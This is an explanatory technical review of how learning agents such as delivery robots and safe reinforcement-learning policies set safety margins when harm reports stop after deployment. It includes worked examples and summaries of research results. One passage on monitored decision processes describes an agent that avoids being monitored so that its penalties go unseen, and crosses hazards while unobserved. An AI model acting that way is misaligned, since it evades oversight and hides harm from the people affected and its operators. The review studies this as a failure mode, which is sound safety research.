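# Safety margins for agents that cannot observe harm after deployment

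## The problem: a learned limit and no reports of harm

A safety margin is the distance a system keeps between its behaviour and the point at which that behaviour would do harm. Bridge builders set such margins from known loads and strengths of steel. Margins are harder to set for agents that learn from data, such as robots, driving software or language models that act for a user, because nobody can tell them exactly where harm begins. They estimate that point during training or testing, from examples that a person, a sensor or a simulator has marked as harmful or harmless. This estimate is a learned safety boundary, which may lie some way off the true one.

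During testing, errors in the agent's learned boundary can be found because someone or something reports each violation, meaning each time the agent crosses the true limit. After release, these reports often stop. The agent keeps working close to its boundary, and neither it nor its operator learns when it has crossed the true limit. Researchers have proposed five main ways to decide how far inside the boundary the agent should stay: tighten the boundary by a bound on its error, overestimate harm on purpose, widen the margin where the model is unsure, calibrate the margin on labelled trials, or keep collecting a little feedback after release.

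### How an agent learns where harm begins

Much of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. Keeping the two apart means that a quick delivery cannot simply cancel out a broken parcel. If π stands for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), J_r(π) for the total reward it can expect and J_c(π) for the total cost, then the constrained decision problem is:

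maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ α

Here α is the risk target, the amount of harm that the operator will accept. The constraint applies to an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on expected accumulated cost does not guarantee that every run stays below the limit.

The textbook version assumes the cost is given, but in practice somebody has to produce it. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, learn it from yes-or-no judgments. The agent completes a run, and an evaluator (a person or a program) reviews it in segments, marking a segment unsafe if the agent entered an unsafe state at any point in it. Every state in the segment inherits that label, and a classifier learns from the labelled states. A state gets a learned cost of 1 if it appeared more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and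 0 otherwise.

With enough labels, this procedure errs on the side of caution. An unsafe state always sits in a segment marked unsafe, so it is always labelled correctly, but a harmless state that tends to occur shortly before accidents may be labelled unsafe too. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that respects the limit on the learned cost also respects it on the true cost, provided that the feedback covers every state. This guarantee may not hold after deployment, because the agent is likely to meet states that no evaluator saw.

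Labels of this kind can take fairly little effort to collect. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trained the same safety filter twice on the same 200 runs, once with a single yes-or-no label per run and once with each run's numeric cost, and the numeric costs gave no advantage. Each run had about a thousand steps, so 200 labels yielded roughly 200,000 labelled states. The boundary was still rough, and 29% of the runs the filter kept were actually unsafe. The test environments were also favourable, because a few easily separated features decided whether a run was safe. Some problems are harder because the agent has to learn both the cost function and the permitted threshold, as in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026).

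An agent with an imperfect boundary can either take an action that crosses the true limit (a violation) or decline one that would have done no harm (a needless refusal). A wider margin reduces violations but increases needless refusals. After release, refusals show up in the operator's figures as late or undone work, while violations may not show up at all. An operator who manages by those figures will see the work lost to a wider margin but not the harm it prevents.

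### Why the reports stop

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent whose rewards come from a human supervisor who then leaves. The task is the same, and the human would still give the same rewards if present, but the agent no longer receives them.

In other cases, the instruments that detect harm during training are unavailable after deployment. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) trained a robot's failure boundary on labels from the simulator, which has direct access to the true state. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) used records of which trials ended in a spill. A robot in a customer's kitchen would have neither the labels nor the records. Old logs can have the same gap. As *Redistribution-based Cost Inference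 Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) points out, data gathered without safety instruments lack cost labels, and a more realistic expectation is a record that a safety monitor halted the run.

Harm may also affect people who cannot contact the operator, or who never notice the harm. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a household robot that spills water while its owner is out. The floor may be dry by the time the owner returns, or the robot may spill only in places where the owner never looks. The owner does not complain in either case, but the spill is as undesirable as one the owner sees.

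Reports that do arrive may come late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that the delay itself matters less than whether the information is still useful for the current prediction. For example, a complaint about a delivery made in dry weather is of little use for predicting harm on the same street in January.

Finally, the decision to act can itself remove the label. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, study systems that either decide a case alone or pass it to a human or a stronger model. One example is the safety monitoring of language models, where a lightweight detector handles some inputs and escalates others. The escalated cases may come back with a correct answer, but the detector may never receive one for the cases it settles alone, which are the ones where its mistakes take effect.

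### A robot that carries fragile parcels

In an invented example, a delivery robot must keep the shock to a parcel below 10 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. Before each manoeuvre, such as taking a kerb at a certain speed, a model predicts the shock. Test parcels carry a sensor but customers' parcels do not, so the engineers can compare predicted and true shocks only during testing. In those tests, the prediction error e, the true shock minus the predicted one, was normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 g.

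The robot keeps a margin of m, so it carries out a manoeuvre only if the predicted shock is at most 10 − m. For simplicity, suppose that each delivery has one critical manoeuvre and that the robot always travels as fast as this rule permits, which makes the predicted shock exactly 10 − m. A violation then occurs whenever e is greater than m. With no margin, this happens on half of all deliveries.

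Caution costs time. Let v be the cost of each additional g of margin, per delivery, and C the cost of each g by which the shock exceeds the limit. The expected loss per delivery is then:

L(m) = C × E[max(e − m, 0)] + v × m

Consider what happens when the operator widens the margin by a very small amount. The delay costs v times that amount on every delivery. The saving is C times that amount, but only on those deliveries where the error would have exceeded the margin. Widening therefore pays for as long as C × P(e > m) is greater than v, and the best margin is the one at which

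P(e > m) = v/C

So the ratio of the two prices plays the part of the risk target α. (Operations researchers use the same reasoning to decide how many newspapers a vendor should stock.) If a g of excess shock costs 20 times as much as a g of margin, v/C is 0.05, and the normal curve gives a margin of 1.64 g. If it costs 100 times as much, v/C is 0.01 and the margin is 2.33 g. With v set to 1, the losses are:

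| Margin | Chance of violation | Loss per delivery, C = 20 | Loss per delivery, C = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 g | 50% | 7.98 | 39.89 |
| 1 g | 16% | 2.67 | 9.33 |
| 1.64 g | 5% | 2.06 | 3.73 |
| 2.33 g | 1% | 2.39 | 2.67 |
| 3 g | 0.1% | 3.01 | 3.04 |

At C = 20, a margin that is 1.36 g too wide adds about 0.95 to the loss, while having no margin adds almost 6. An operator who is unsure of the weights in the loss should therefore lean towards a wider margin. Multiplying the damage per g by five widens the best margin by only 0.69 g, because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. If the robot's errors had a longer tail, reducing the chance of harm from 5% to 1% would probably require a much larger increase in the margin.

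### When the errors change after release

The formula works only if the distribution of errors is known and stays as it was in testing. A few dozen test deliveries give only a rough idea of how often an error of 2.33 g occurs, and even a perfect estimate from the test course may not hold on the customers' streets.

Under covariate shift, situations change in frequency while the harm caused in each stays the same. Suppose the model's errors on cobblestones have a standard deviation of 2 g, and the test course had hardly any cobblestones. In an old town where every route is cobbled, the 1.64 g margin fails on about 21% of deliveries instead of 5%.

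Concept shift is a change in how much harm a given situation or action causes. For example, the robot's suspension might wear out, so that the same kerb at the same speed produces 1 g more shock than before. The chance of a violation at the same margin then rises to about 26%. The route, speed and camera images can all look the same as in testing, so no monitor that uses only those inputs is guaranteed to detect the change.

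### Margins that tune themselves

An agent that observes its losses can adjust its safety margin during deployment. In *Conformal Decision Theory* (2023), a single number sets how cautious a robot is as it moves among pedestrians, and an algorithm adjusts that number according to the losses observed after each action. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the method, the agent becomes more conservative after a loss and less conservative after a safe action, and its average loss converges to α or less. The guarantee requires the agent to observe its losses, but it needs no assumption about how the world behaves, so it would still hold with worn suspension or on cobbled streets.

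*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) gives a particularly simple rule of this type. The paper uses it to size prediction sets (sets of possible answers meant to contain the true one), but it works equally well for a margin. The rule adds η(1 − α) to the margin after a reported violation and subtracts ηα otherwise. The step size η determines how fast the margin moves.

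With η = 0.1 g and α = 0.05, each reported violation widens the parcel robot's margin by 0.095 g, and each delivery without a report narrows it by 0.005 g. These changes balance when one delivery in twenty is a violation, so while the sensors are in place the margin settles close to 1.64 g, and nobody needs to know the standard deviation. This agrees with the earlier formula because the rule takes small downhill steps on the quantile loss, which, with α = v/C, is the robot's L(m) up to a scale factor and a term that does not depend on the margin.

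Without the sensors, the robot counts every delivery as one without a violation and reduces the margin by 0.005 g each time. A margin of 2 g is gone after 400 deliveries, even if every parcel arrived broken. With the errors measured in testing, the chance of a violation rises from 2% on the first delivery to 16% after 200 and 50% after 400. The expected total over those 400 deliveries is about 78 violations, while the risk target allows 20. The rule keeps reducing the margin below zero, so after 600 deliveries without a report of harm the robot plans for shocks of 11 g.

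Wang and colleagues prove a bound that covers this case. When reports are correct, the gap between the actual violation rate and α shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds. Incorrect reports add two terms to the bound on that gap. One is the imbalance between false alarms and missed violations, as a share of all rounds, and the other allows for drift in the threshold. If every violation goes unreported, both terms grow with the number of violations, which nobody can observe.

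Bad feedback can also make a rule too cautious. This happened in an image-classification experiment where Wang and colleagues flipped reports at random in both directions. With a target error rate of 10%, most rounds are successes, so most random flips produce false alarms. When harm is never reported, the only errors are missed violations, which push the rule towards danger. One of their remedies is to ignore the reports whenever the threshold has moved so far that the outcome is certain. This helps very late when no harm is reported, because it stops the threshold from falling only once a violation is bound to occur.

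A better repair is to treat a missing report as missing information, not as evidence of no harm. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) describes a variant that moves the threshold only when an outcome is observed, and divides the step by the probability of observing it. If one parcel in ten carried a sensor, the margin would change only after those deliveries, in steps ten times as large. This stops the drift, but the probability has to be above zero and the operator has to know it. With no sensors, the margin stays at its last value, and the robot again relies on its errors not changing.

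The repair also depends on being able to recognise missing information. *LiSA* (2026) tests a guardrail that keeps adapting after release. A guardrail is a filter that allows or refuses requests. At the end of each simulated day, this one receives every case it got wrong and no others, so it can assume it handled any unreported case correctly. A courier who hears only from customers who complain cannot assume the same, since some customers will blame the packaging and others will not bother to write.

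### The monitored decision process

Parisi and colleagues formalise this situation as a monitored Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a reward that the agent sees at every step. The monitored version adds a monitor with its own states, such as a sensor being on or off, and its own actions, such as a request to be watched. At each step the environment produces a reward r. A monitor function takes r and the monitor's state and action, and returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". Kazemipour and colleagues assume a truthful monitor, which always returns either the true reward or ⊥. The agent's task is to maximise the sum of the true rewards, including hidden ones, plus any reward or penalty from the monitor itself.

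Such penalties matter when an agent can choose to be monitored. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a corridor with a button that makes the rewards visible once the agent has pressed it, and the agent loses some reward for each step on which they stay visible. The parcel robot has no such button. Its monitor is on during testing and off at the customer's door, and the robot cannot change that. The definition covers rewards, but a violation can be treated as a negative reward, and the damage to a parcel depends on the shock, not on whether a sensor recorded it.

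The result then depends on how the agent treats ⊥. In a small example by Parisi and colleagues, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and sees its rewards only if it asks to be monitored. Its best true total is 0, which it gets by going back and forth between B and C. But if it counts ⊥ as zero, it can leave negative rewards out of its total by not asking to be monitored, and it ends up moving between A and B for an apparent total of 2. In a grid with penalty squares worth −10, the agent that counted ⊥ as zero learned to walk across them unmonitored. The self-tuning margin also fails because it counts ⊥ as zero.

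How much an agent can learn depends on which rewards stay hidden. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, call a problem solvable if some policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe, and unsolvable if no such policy exists. They call it hopeless if every policy is best under some such function, as when the agent never sees any reward. Taken alone, the parcel robot's working life after release is hopeless. (For outcomes that an agent can never see, Kazemipour and colleagues define the best policy as the one that does best if each outcome has its worst possible value.) But the robot still has the model it learned in testing, so the practical question is how well that model carries over to places where nobody is checking.

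Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested this with a simulated plant-watering robot that could see rewards only in the left half of a room. The robot learned a model of the reward there and used the model's predictions everywhere. It watered plants about equally well in both halves, and the ratio of the model's average squared errors in the two halves was 1.004. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half only, where watering one carried a penalty of −1 that the robot never saw. This is an extreme case of covariate shift, because watering a cactus was always harmful and only the presence of cacti was new. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants beside them, although the two looked different in its input, and the error ratio rose above two billion.

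## Tightening the limit by a bound on the error

Control engineers use constraint tightening to deal with an imperfect model. They work out the largest error the model can make, subtract it from the limit, and let the machine plan freely within the stricter limit. If the parcel robot never underestimates a shock by more than 3 g, it can plan for shocks of up to 7 g and no parcel will receive a shock above 10 g.

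The method suits an agent that will receive no reports of harm after release. The engineers set the margin beforehand, while the test parcels still carry sensors, and anyone can ask how they arrived at 3 g. The margin doesn't depend on customer reports, so as long as the error stays below 3 g, the ten-thousandth delivery is as safe as the first. The self-tuning margin, by contrast, had shrunk to zero after 400 deliveries without a report.

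### From one kerb to a whole journey

Subtraction is enough for a single kerb. On a journey, an action can be harmless in itself and still leave the machine with no harmless action to take next, as when a car speeds up before a bend that is too sharp for it. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, describe a filter that guards against this. A learned controller proposes an action, and the filter searches for a safe plan that begins with it. In their example, a simulated car on a narrow road, the search works as follows:

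1. The filter predicts the path the car would take over the next 30 time steps if its model were exact.
2. Around each point of that path, it marks out the set of places where model errors and random disturbances could put the real car. A second controller steers the car back towards the predicted path, so that errors do not pile up and the set stays small.
3. It shrinks the road by the size of this set. If the predicted path stays inside the shrunken road, the real path stays inside the real one.
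4. It requires the path to end in a state that a simple controller can keep safe indefinitely. For the car, this means driving straight along the middle of the road at a steady speed.

If such a plan exists, the filter allows the proposed action. If not, it substitutes the closest action that begins a safe plan. If the car starts with a safe plan, it will always have one to fall back on, because it can follow the rest of its previous plan and then remain in the final safe state.

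Wabersich and colleagues built the model and the margins from 30 seconds of driving data. The filter reduced the permitted distance from the centre of the road from 1 m to 0.87 m, and the acceleration the car could plan on from 2 to 0.44 metres per second squared. Without the filter, the car repeatedly left the road during its first 30 learning episodes, and with it the car never did. Over 100 experiments, the filtered car learned only slightly more slowly and drove only slightly worse on average, presumably because the task seldom required the acceleration it had lost.

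### A margin for errors that have no largest value

The 3 g bound has a weakness. The parcel robot's errors follow a normal distribution, which has no largest value, and an error above 3 g will turn up about once in 740 manoeuvres. A robot that had to rule out violations altogether could never move. Engineers therefore often use a chance constraint, which requires only that the limit hold with a probability of at least 1 − α. With normal errors, the tightened limit is:

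predicted value ≤ limit − z × s

Here z is the normal quantile for the chosen α, and s is the standard deviation of the error in the direction of the constraint. The direction matters when errors have several dimensions. For example, an error in the car's position along the road brings it no closer to the edge, so only the sideways error counts. For a constraint aᵀx ≤ b and errors with covariance matrix Σ, s is √(aᵀΣa). The parcel robot's error has one dimension, and s is 1 g. At α = 1%, z is 2.33, which lowers the limit to 7.67 g.

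*Safe Machine-Learning-supported Model Predictive Force and Motion Control in Robotics* (Matschek, Bethge and Findeisen, 2023) applies this rule to a task much like the parcel robot's, in which a lightweight arm writes on a soft surface without pressing too hard. A learned model predicts the contact force from the arm's position and gives a variance for each prediction, which the controller uses to lower the force limit. Because the model's uncertainty is in the force and not in the arm's motion, the engineers can calculate the margins in advance, without tracking how errors spread through a plan. Matschek and colleagues demonstrated the controller in simulation and on a real arm.

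The quantile is correct only if the errors are normal. If the engineers trust the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution, a version of Chebyshev's inequality that holds for any distribution gives a margin of 9.95 g at α = 1%. This leaves the robot 0.05 g, so it would hardly move. Almost all of the 7.67 g therefore depends on assuming that the tail is normal, and the tail is the part of the distribution that test data describe least well. Engineers can avoid assuming a shape by setting the margin from ranked test errors, but that method has its own assumptions.

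### Risk per step and risk per mission

A 1% chance of harm adds up when the robot takes it many times. Suppose each delivery has 20 critical manoeuvres instead of one. If the errors are independent, a robot that accepts a 1% risk at each manoeuvre has an 18% chance of at least one violation during the delivery. For fragile goods, the risk per delivery is usually the one to control, because a broken vase is the same loss to the customer whichever manoeuvre broke it.

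The simplest remedy is to divide the 1% allowance for the whole delivery equally among its 20 manoeuvres, which gives 0.05% for each. The quantile rises to 3.29, and the planned limit falls to about 6.7 g. This works whether or not the errors are independent, because by Boole's inequality the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For 200 manoeuvres the margin would be 3.89 g, so under a normal curve ten times as many manoeuvres add only 0.6 g to it.

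Equal division can waste margin when the errors share a cause. If the robot has the wrong weight for a parcel, it may make the same error at every kerb. In the extreme case where all 20 errors are identical, the 2.33 g margin already holds the risk per delivery to 1%, and the extra 0.96 g only slows the robot down. Equal division also requires the engineers to know the number of steps in advance.

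In *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*, Lew, Sharma and colleagues (2020) avoid both problems. They study robots with unknown properties that stay fixed for the whole task, such as the mass of a new payload. They construct one set of possible models that contains the true model throughout the task with probability 1 − α, instead of assigning a little risk to every step. The robot then plans a path that is safe under every model in the set, so it fails only if the true model lies outside the set, however long the task takes. If the set is too large for any safe path to the goal, the robot first makes safe movements to learn more about the unknown properties.

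Many published guarantees apply only to single steps. For example, the simulated car's set of errors covers 98% of cases at each step, and a run lasts 60 steps. If failures were independent, a car that exactly met that standard would complete a run without a violation only 30% of the time. The filtered car did much better, which suggests that the calculated set was considerably larger than the real errors.

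### When the model is learned from data

A learned model makes the margin depend on how much data there is and where it came from. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, work this out for a machine that learns its own dynamics while it runs. Up to a scale factor for each constraint, their margin is:

d × n × β / √λ + √(2rn/α)

The first term covers errors in the learned model. It is proportional to d, the size of the region where the machine operates, because the model predicts the next state by multiplying its coefficients by the current state and action. A small error in a coefficient therefore causes a larger error in the prediction far from the origin. Here n is the number of dimensions, β is a confidence factor that grows slowly with the amount of data, and λ measures how much data the machine has in the direction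 it has explored least. If the machine keeps exploring every direction, λ grows and the first term shrinks to zero. This does not happen if all the data come from one kind of movement, however much data there is.

The second term covers random noise with a variance of up to r, and more data about the model do not reduce it. With the parcel robot's numbers (one dimension, a variance of 1 and an α of 1%), it comes to 14.1 g, which is more than the limit itself. The term is this large because it again comes from an inequality that makes little use of the shape of the distribution. Farokhi and colleagues also give a version that estimates the noise from data. Neither version has a final safe region, and the guarantee applies only while the filter can find a permitted action. The researchers leave to later work the conditions under which it can always find one.

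In *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023) take a more direct approach and learn the margin itself. Their controller tries a margin, records at each step whether the limit held, and fits a curve that predicts how often each possible margin would succeed. It then moves to the smallest margin that the curve predicts will be adequate. At every hundredth update it picks a margin at random, so that it does not overlook part of the range.

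Capone and colleagues compared this method with three existing ones on a simulated power converter. One derives the margin from an interval of likely noise values, another from the set of states the noise could produce, and the third from random samples. The learned margin came within one percentage point of each target rate and gave the lowest average operating cost. Its advantage was greatest under uniform noise, where the first two methods rely on Chebyshev's inequality. Under normal noise, the interval method did about as well, so learning the margin gains little when engineers already know the right curve.

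The learned margin has two drawbacks for an agent that will lose its harm reports. First, it must be learned before release, which takes a great deal of labelled experience (150 rounds of 5,000 recorded outcomes in the comparison) and may cause frequent violations while small margins are tried. Second, it is as narrow as the target allows, which leaves no room for the errors to grow later. In one long simulation, the limit held 89.1% of the time, very close to the 90% target.

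### What safety filters achieve on robots

Recent experiments show large reductions in violations, though often not to zero. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) added a filter to trained policies, which changes any command that the robot's model predicts would break a limit. On a real humanoid robot running a policy trained for safety, the filter reduced violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. On a robot arm, it eliminated them. Under demanding speed commands, the filter also kept the humanoid running for longer because violations no longer triggered a shutdown, so safety and performance did not conflict in this case.

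The remaining violations come from differences between the robot and the filter's model of it. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) ran 100 trials for each method in each experiment, playing movements at half to twice their normal speed. A filter that modelled only positions reduced violations, but the body overshot. Filters that also modelled forces left only minor violations. Without a filter, the policy broke the limits even under conditions from its training.

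A margin partly protects against such differences. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a robot arm carrying 7.5 kg past an obstacle with a safety model that assumed 6.8 kg. With a small buffer on the learned measure of safety, 80% of runs were safe, compared with 30% and 40% for two other controllers. One run in five still failed in a laboratory where people were watching.

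The loss of performance depends heavily on how the filter decides what to block. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a person steers a humanoid towards a switch, and a filter keeps its tool 50 mm away from neighbouring equipment. Over 12 attempts, the filter changed 8% of commands in one arrangement and 27% in the other. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), unfiltered policies broke limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes, and filtered ones never did under normal test conditions. However, a strict first version of the filter let through only 4.4% of a robot arm's proposals. It blocked most of the others because they failed an additional test of whether each plan improved on the last, not because they were dangerous. Loosening that test raised the share to 97.1%. An operator with a slow robot should therefore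 find out which rule is responsible before reducing the margin.

### Budgets for harm that adds up

Some harm accumulates, such as wear on a parcel's contents over many small bumps. Here the operator sets a limit on the total harm over the whole run, and tightening the limit means planning for less harm than it allows. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot experiment.

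Let α be the budget, m the margin, H the number of steps and ε the average error in predicting the cost of a step. If the agent plans to spend α − m, its expected spending is at most α − m + εH. The margin therefore has to exceed εH, the error per step multiplied by the length of the run. (The formal assumption in the paper subtracts only m/2, which covers the errors only if εH is below m/2, so it is safer to subtract all of m.)

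Suppose each of the robot's 20 manoeuvres does between 0 and 1 unit of damage, the limit on total damage is 10 units, and the error bound ε is 0.1 per manoeuvre. The errors can add up to 2 units, so the robot should plan for no more than 8 units of damage. On a route with 100 manoeuvres and the same limit, the errors could add up to 10 units, so no plan with any predicted damage would be safe enough. Long tasks therefore need either very accurate damage predictions or higher limits.

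This protects only the average. Su and colleagues also bound the chance that a single run exceeds its budget, by exp(−(m − εH)²/(2Hc²)), where c is the most of the budget that one step can use. With 20 manoeuvres and a margin of 4 units, the bound is 90%, which gives almost no assurance. Reducing it to 1% would take a margin of about 15.6 units, more than the budget. The real risk is probably much lower, but this formula does not prove it.

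Su and colleagues produce the margin through the training data. They discard every recorded run that went over the budget and relabel the rest as if each had used the budget exactly. The agent therefore learns to associate the full budget with behaviour that mostly used less. This kept the average cost within the budget on 35 of 38 benchmark tasks. Across one group of tasks, the agent used 73% of its budget and earned a normalised reward of 0.42, while an earlier method of the same type earned 0.54 but exceeded the budget by 6%. In two of the three failures, both on driving tasks, the agent used about twice its budget.

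### Clearance trained into the policy

Filters require the positions of obstacles, which the agent sometimes cannot observe. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars whose size and exact position it could not sense. One version of the reward penalised only collisions. The other also penalised coming within 80 mm of a pillar, more heavily the closer the arm came to the surface. Hao trained 30 policies with each reward on pillars of 30 mm radius, then tested them on pillars of up to 55 mm radius.

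The policies that only had to avoid collisions passed 9.6 mm from the pillars on average, because a wider margin lengthened the path without earning any reward. Those with the proximity penalty kept 47.9 mm away. With pillars of the original size, the two groups reached the goal without a collision in 92.5% and 94.3% of attempts, a difference well within chance. With the largest pillars, the figures were 9.5% and 89.4%. A test on the original pillars alone would have shown no benefit from the wider margin, only a path about 19% longer.

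Raising the collision penalty was not a reliable substitute for a proximity penalty. When Hao multiplied the collision penalty by 25, only one of ten policies still succeeded in at least half its attempts with the largest pillars. When he multiplied it by 50, only two did. Unlike a proximity penalty, a collision penalty does not distinguish a near miss from a path that stays well clear of the pillar.

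The clearance is still a fixed distance. The arm does not detect that the pillars have grown, so it follows the same path and loses a millimetre of clearance for each millimetre of added radius. At a radius of 55 mm, it has 22.9 mm of clearance left on average and collides in 5.3% of attempts. The clearance is also much smaller than the 80 mm in the reward, because the policy trades off proximity against path length. An engineer who uses this method has to measure the margin after training.

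These results come from one simulated task with the pillars in nearly the same place every time. The arm could also pass through a pillar and continue, so collisions had unusually mild consequences. Hao did not compare the method with training on pillars of varying size, an obvious alternative when engineers expect the size to change.

### Where the bound comes from

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody had to learn or assume the bound. Farokhi and colleagues' filter learns its model from data, but it has to be given upper limits on the noise, the model's coefficients and the operating region in advance. Wabersich and colleagues can calculate an error bound for a limited region, but their linear model's error grows without limit outside it, so they assume a bound there. In *From Data to Predictive Control*, Balim, Carron and colleagues (2024) calculate a set of plausible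 models that is exactly right only as the amount of data becomes infinite, and then assume that the set is valid for the data they have.

Testing can support a bound, but showing that a risk is small takes many tests. If 300 independent test manoeuvres produce no error above the margin, the engineers can be 95% confident that such errors occur less than 1% of the time. To show the 0.05% that the 20-manoeuvre delivery requires, they would need about 6,000 manoeuvres with no such error. The results also apply only to the conditions of the test course.

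Defenders of the method can reply that the assumption is at least written down. A reviewer who reads that the shock error will not exceed 3 g can ask whether this holds on cobblestones and have the engineers measure it. Lew and colleagues rely on two assumptions about the quality of the training, and engineers can check both before the robot is released. By contrast, nobody can find the 47.9 mm of clearance by reading the weights of Hao's policies. Writing the assumption down is an advantage only if someone checks it, and an assumption about untested conditions is still a guess, however clearly it is stated.

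It also matters how badly a margin fails when its assumption is wrong. The table applies the two changes from the previous section to the parcel robot: worn suspension, which adds 1 g to every shock, and cobblestones, which double the standard deviation of the errors.

| Basis of the margin | Planned limit | Violations per manoeuvre, as tested | Worn suspension | Cobblestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
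| 1% risk per manoeuvre | 7.67 g | 1% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Error bound of 3 g | 7.00 g | 0.13% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 1% risk over 20 manoeuvres | 6.71 g | 0.05% | 1.1% | 5.0% |

Wider margins are safer in every column, but the smallest stated risks are too low by the largest factor after conditions change. On cobblestones, the actual risk is about 12 times the stated 1% and 100 times the stated 0.05%. An operator should therefore treat a very small stated probability mainly as a reason for a wide margin, and should not expect that rate on the street.

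What the bound describes determines whether anyone notices the change. Farokhi et al. and Lew et al. bound errors in predicting the machine's own motion, which it can keep measuring after release without harm reports. The parcel robot could check its predicted speed and tilt this way, but not its prediction of the shock inside a customer's parcel, which is where the error that the 3 g is meant to cover arises.

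## Overestimating harm on purpose

Engineers can raise the estimate of harm instead of lowering the limit. For a single kerb the two methods can be identical, because adding 3 g to every predicted shock blocks the same manoeuvres as lowering the limit to 7 g. They differ when the addition varies between situations, or when the harm lies several steps ahead. A pessimistic estimate of harm can be highest where data are scarce, and it can include the later consequences of an action, so that a car slows down before a bend.

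Overestimating harm also helps because an agent that searches for the best permitted action tends to find actions whose harm its model has underestimated. Suppose the parcel robot can cross a kerb in ten ways, each of which would produce a shock of 11 g. If the prediction errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 g, each way has a 16% chance of a predicted shock below 10 g. There is then an 82% chance that at least one of the ten looks safe, and the robot will choose it. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) lists errors in the estimated total cost among the causes of violations in agents that learn from stored experience. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that overestimates spread less to the agent's other estimates, because the agent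 tends to avoid actions with a high estimated cost.

### A critic that overestimates failure

In reinforcement learning, a critic is a learned function that predicts the future reward or cost of taking an action in a given state. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained a critic to overestimate the chance of catastrophic failure, using only a signal of whether the agent had failed.

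Ordinary training moves each estimate Q(s, a) towards a target, which is the cost just observed plus γ times the estimate for the next step. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Over many updates, the cost of a failure spreads back to the states that lead to it. If γ is 0.99 and failure is certain in 20 steps, the estimate settles at about 0.82. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

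w × (average Q of actions in the data − average Q of actions the policy would choose) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

Minimising this loss raises the estimates for the policy's own actions and lowers them for actions in the data. If the critic can store a separate value for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives:

Q(s, a) = target + w × (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, and b(a|s) is the action's share of the data for that state. If the policy chooses an action ten times as often as it occurs in the data, the estimate rises by 9w, and if the two frequencies match, the estimate doesn't change. The critic slightly lowers the estimate for actions that the policy chooses less often than they occur in the data, so it overestimates harm on average over the policy's choices but not for every action.

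When acting, the agent draws actions from its policy until one has an estimate below a threshold T. If 100 attempts produce none, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. The threshold depends on observed failures:

T = (1 − γ)(α − F)

F is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training. The guarantee holds with high probability after each policy update:

chance of failure ≤ α + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2ρ) × γA/(1 − γ)²

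The term ζ is the sampling error in F, Δ is the average overestimate, and ρ limits how much the policy may change in one update. A is the largest expected change in failure risk that switching to the new policy causes in any state. The bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.01, the last term is about 1,400 times A, and Δ must be about 14 times A to cancel it.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the critic on five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. It reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Failures still occurred when the researchers set the risk target to zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The critic also needs some failures to learn from.

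Like the self-tuning margin, the threshold T loosens if missing reports count as successes. With an α of 3% and a last measured failure rate of 2%, T would triple, so the operator has to freeze both T and the critic at release.

### Putting the pessimism where it is needed

A critic that overestimates harm almost everywhere can leave the agent without guidance. The agent improves its policy by following the slope of the estimated cost, and if every action looks about equally dangerous, there is hardly any slope to follow. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) measured the squared error in this slope, compared with the true cost map, for a simulated car that had to reach a goal among hazards. The error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

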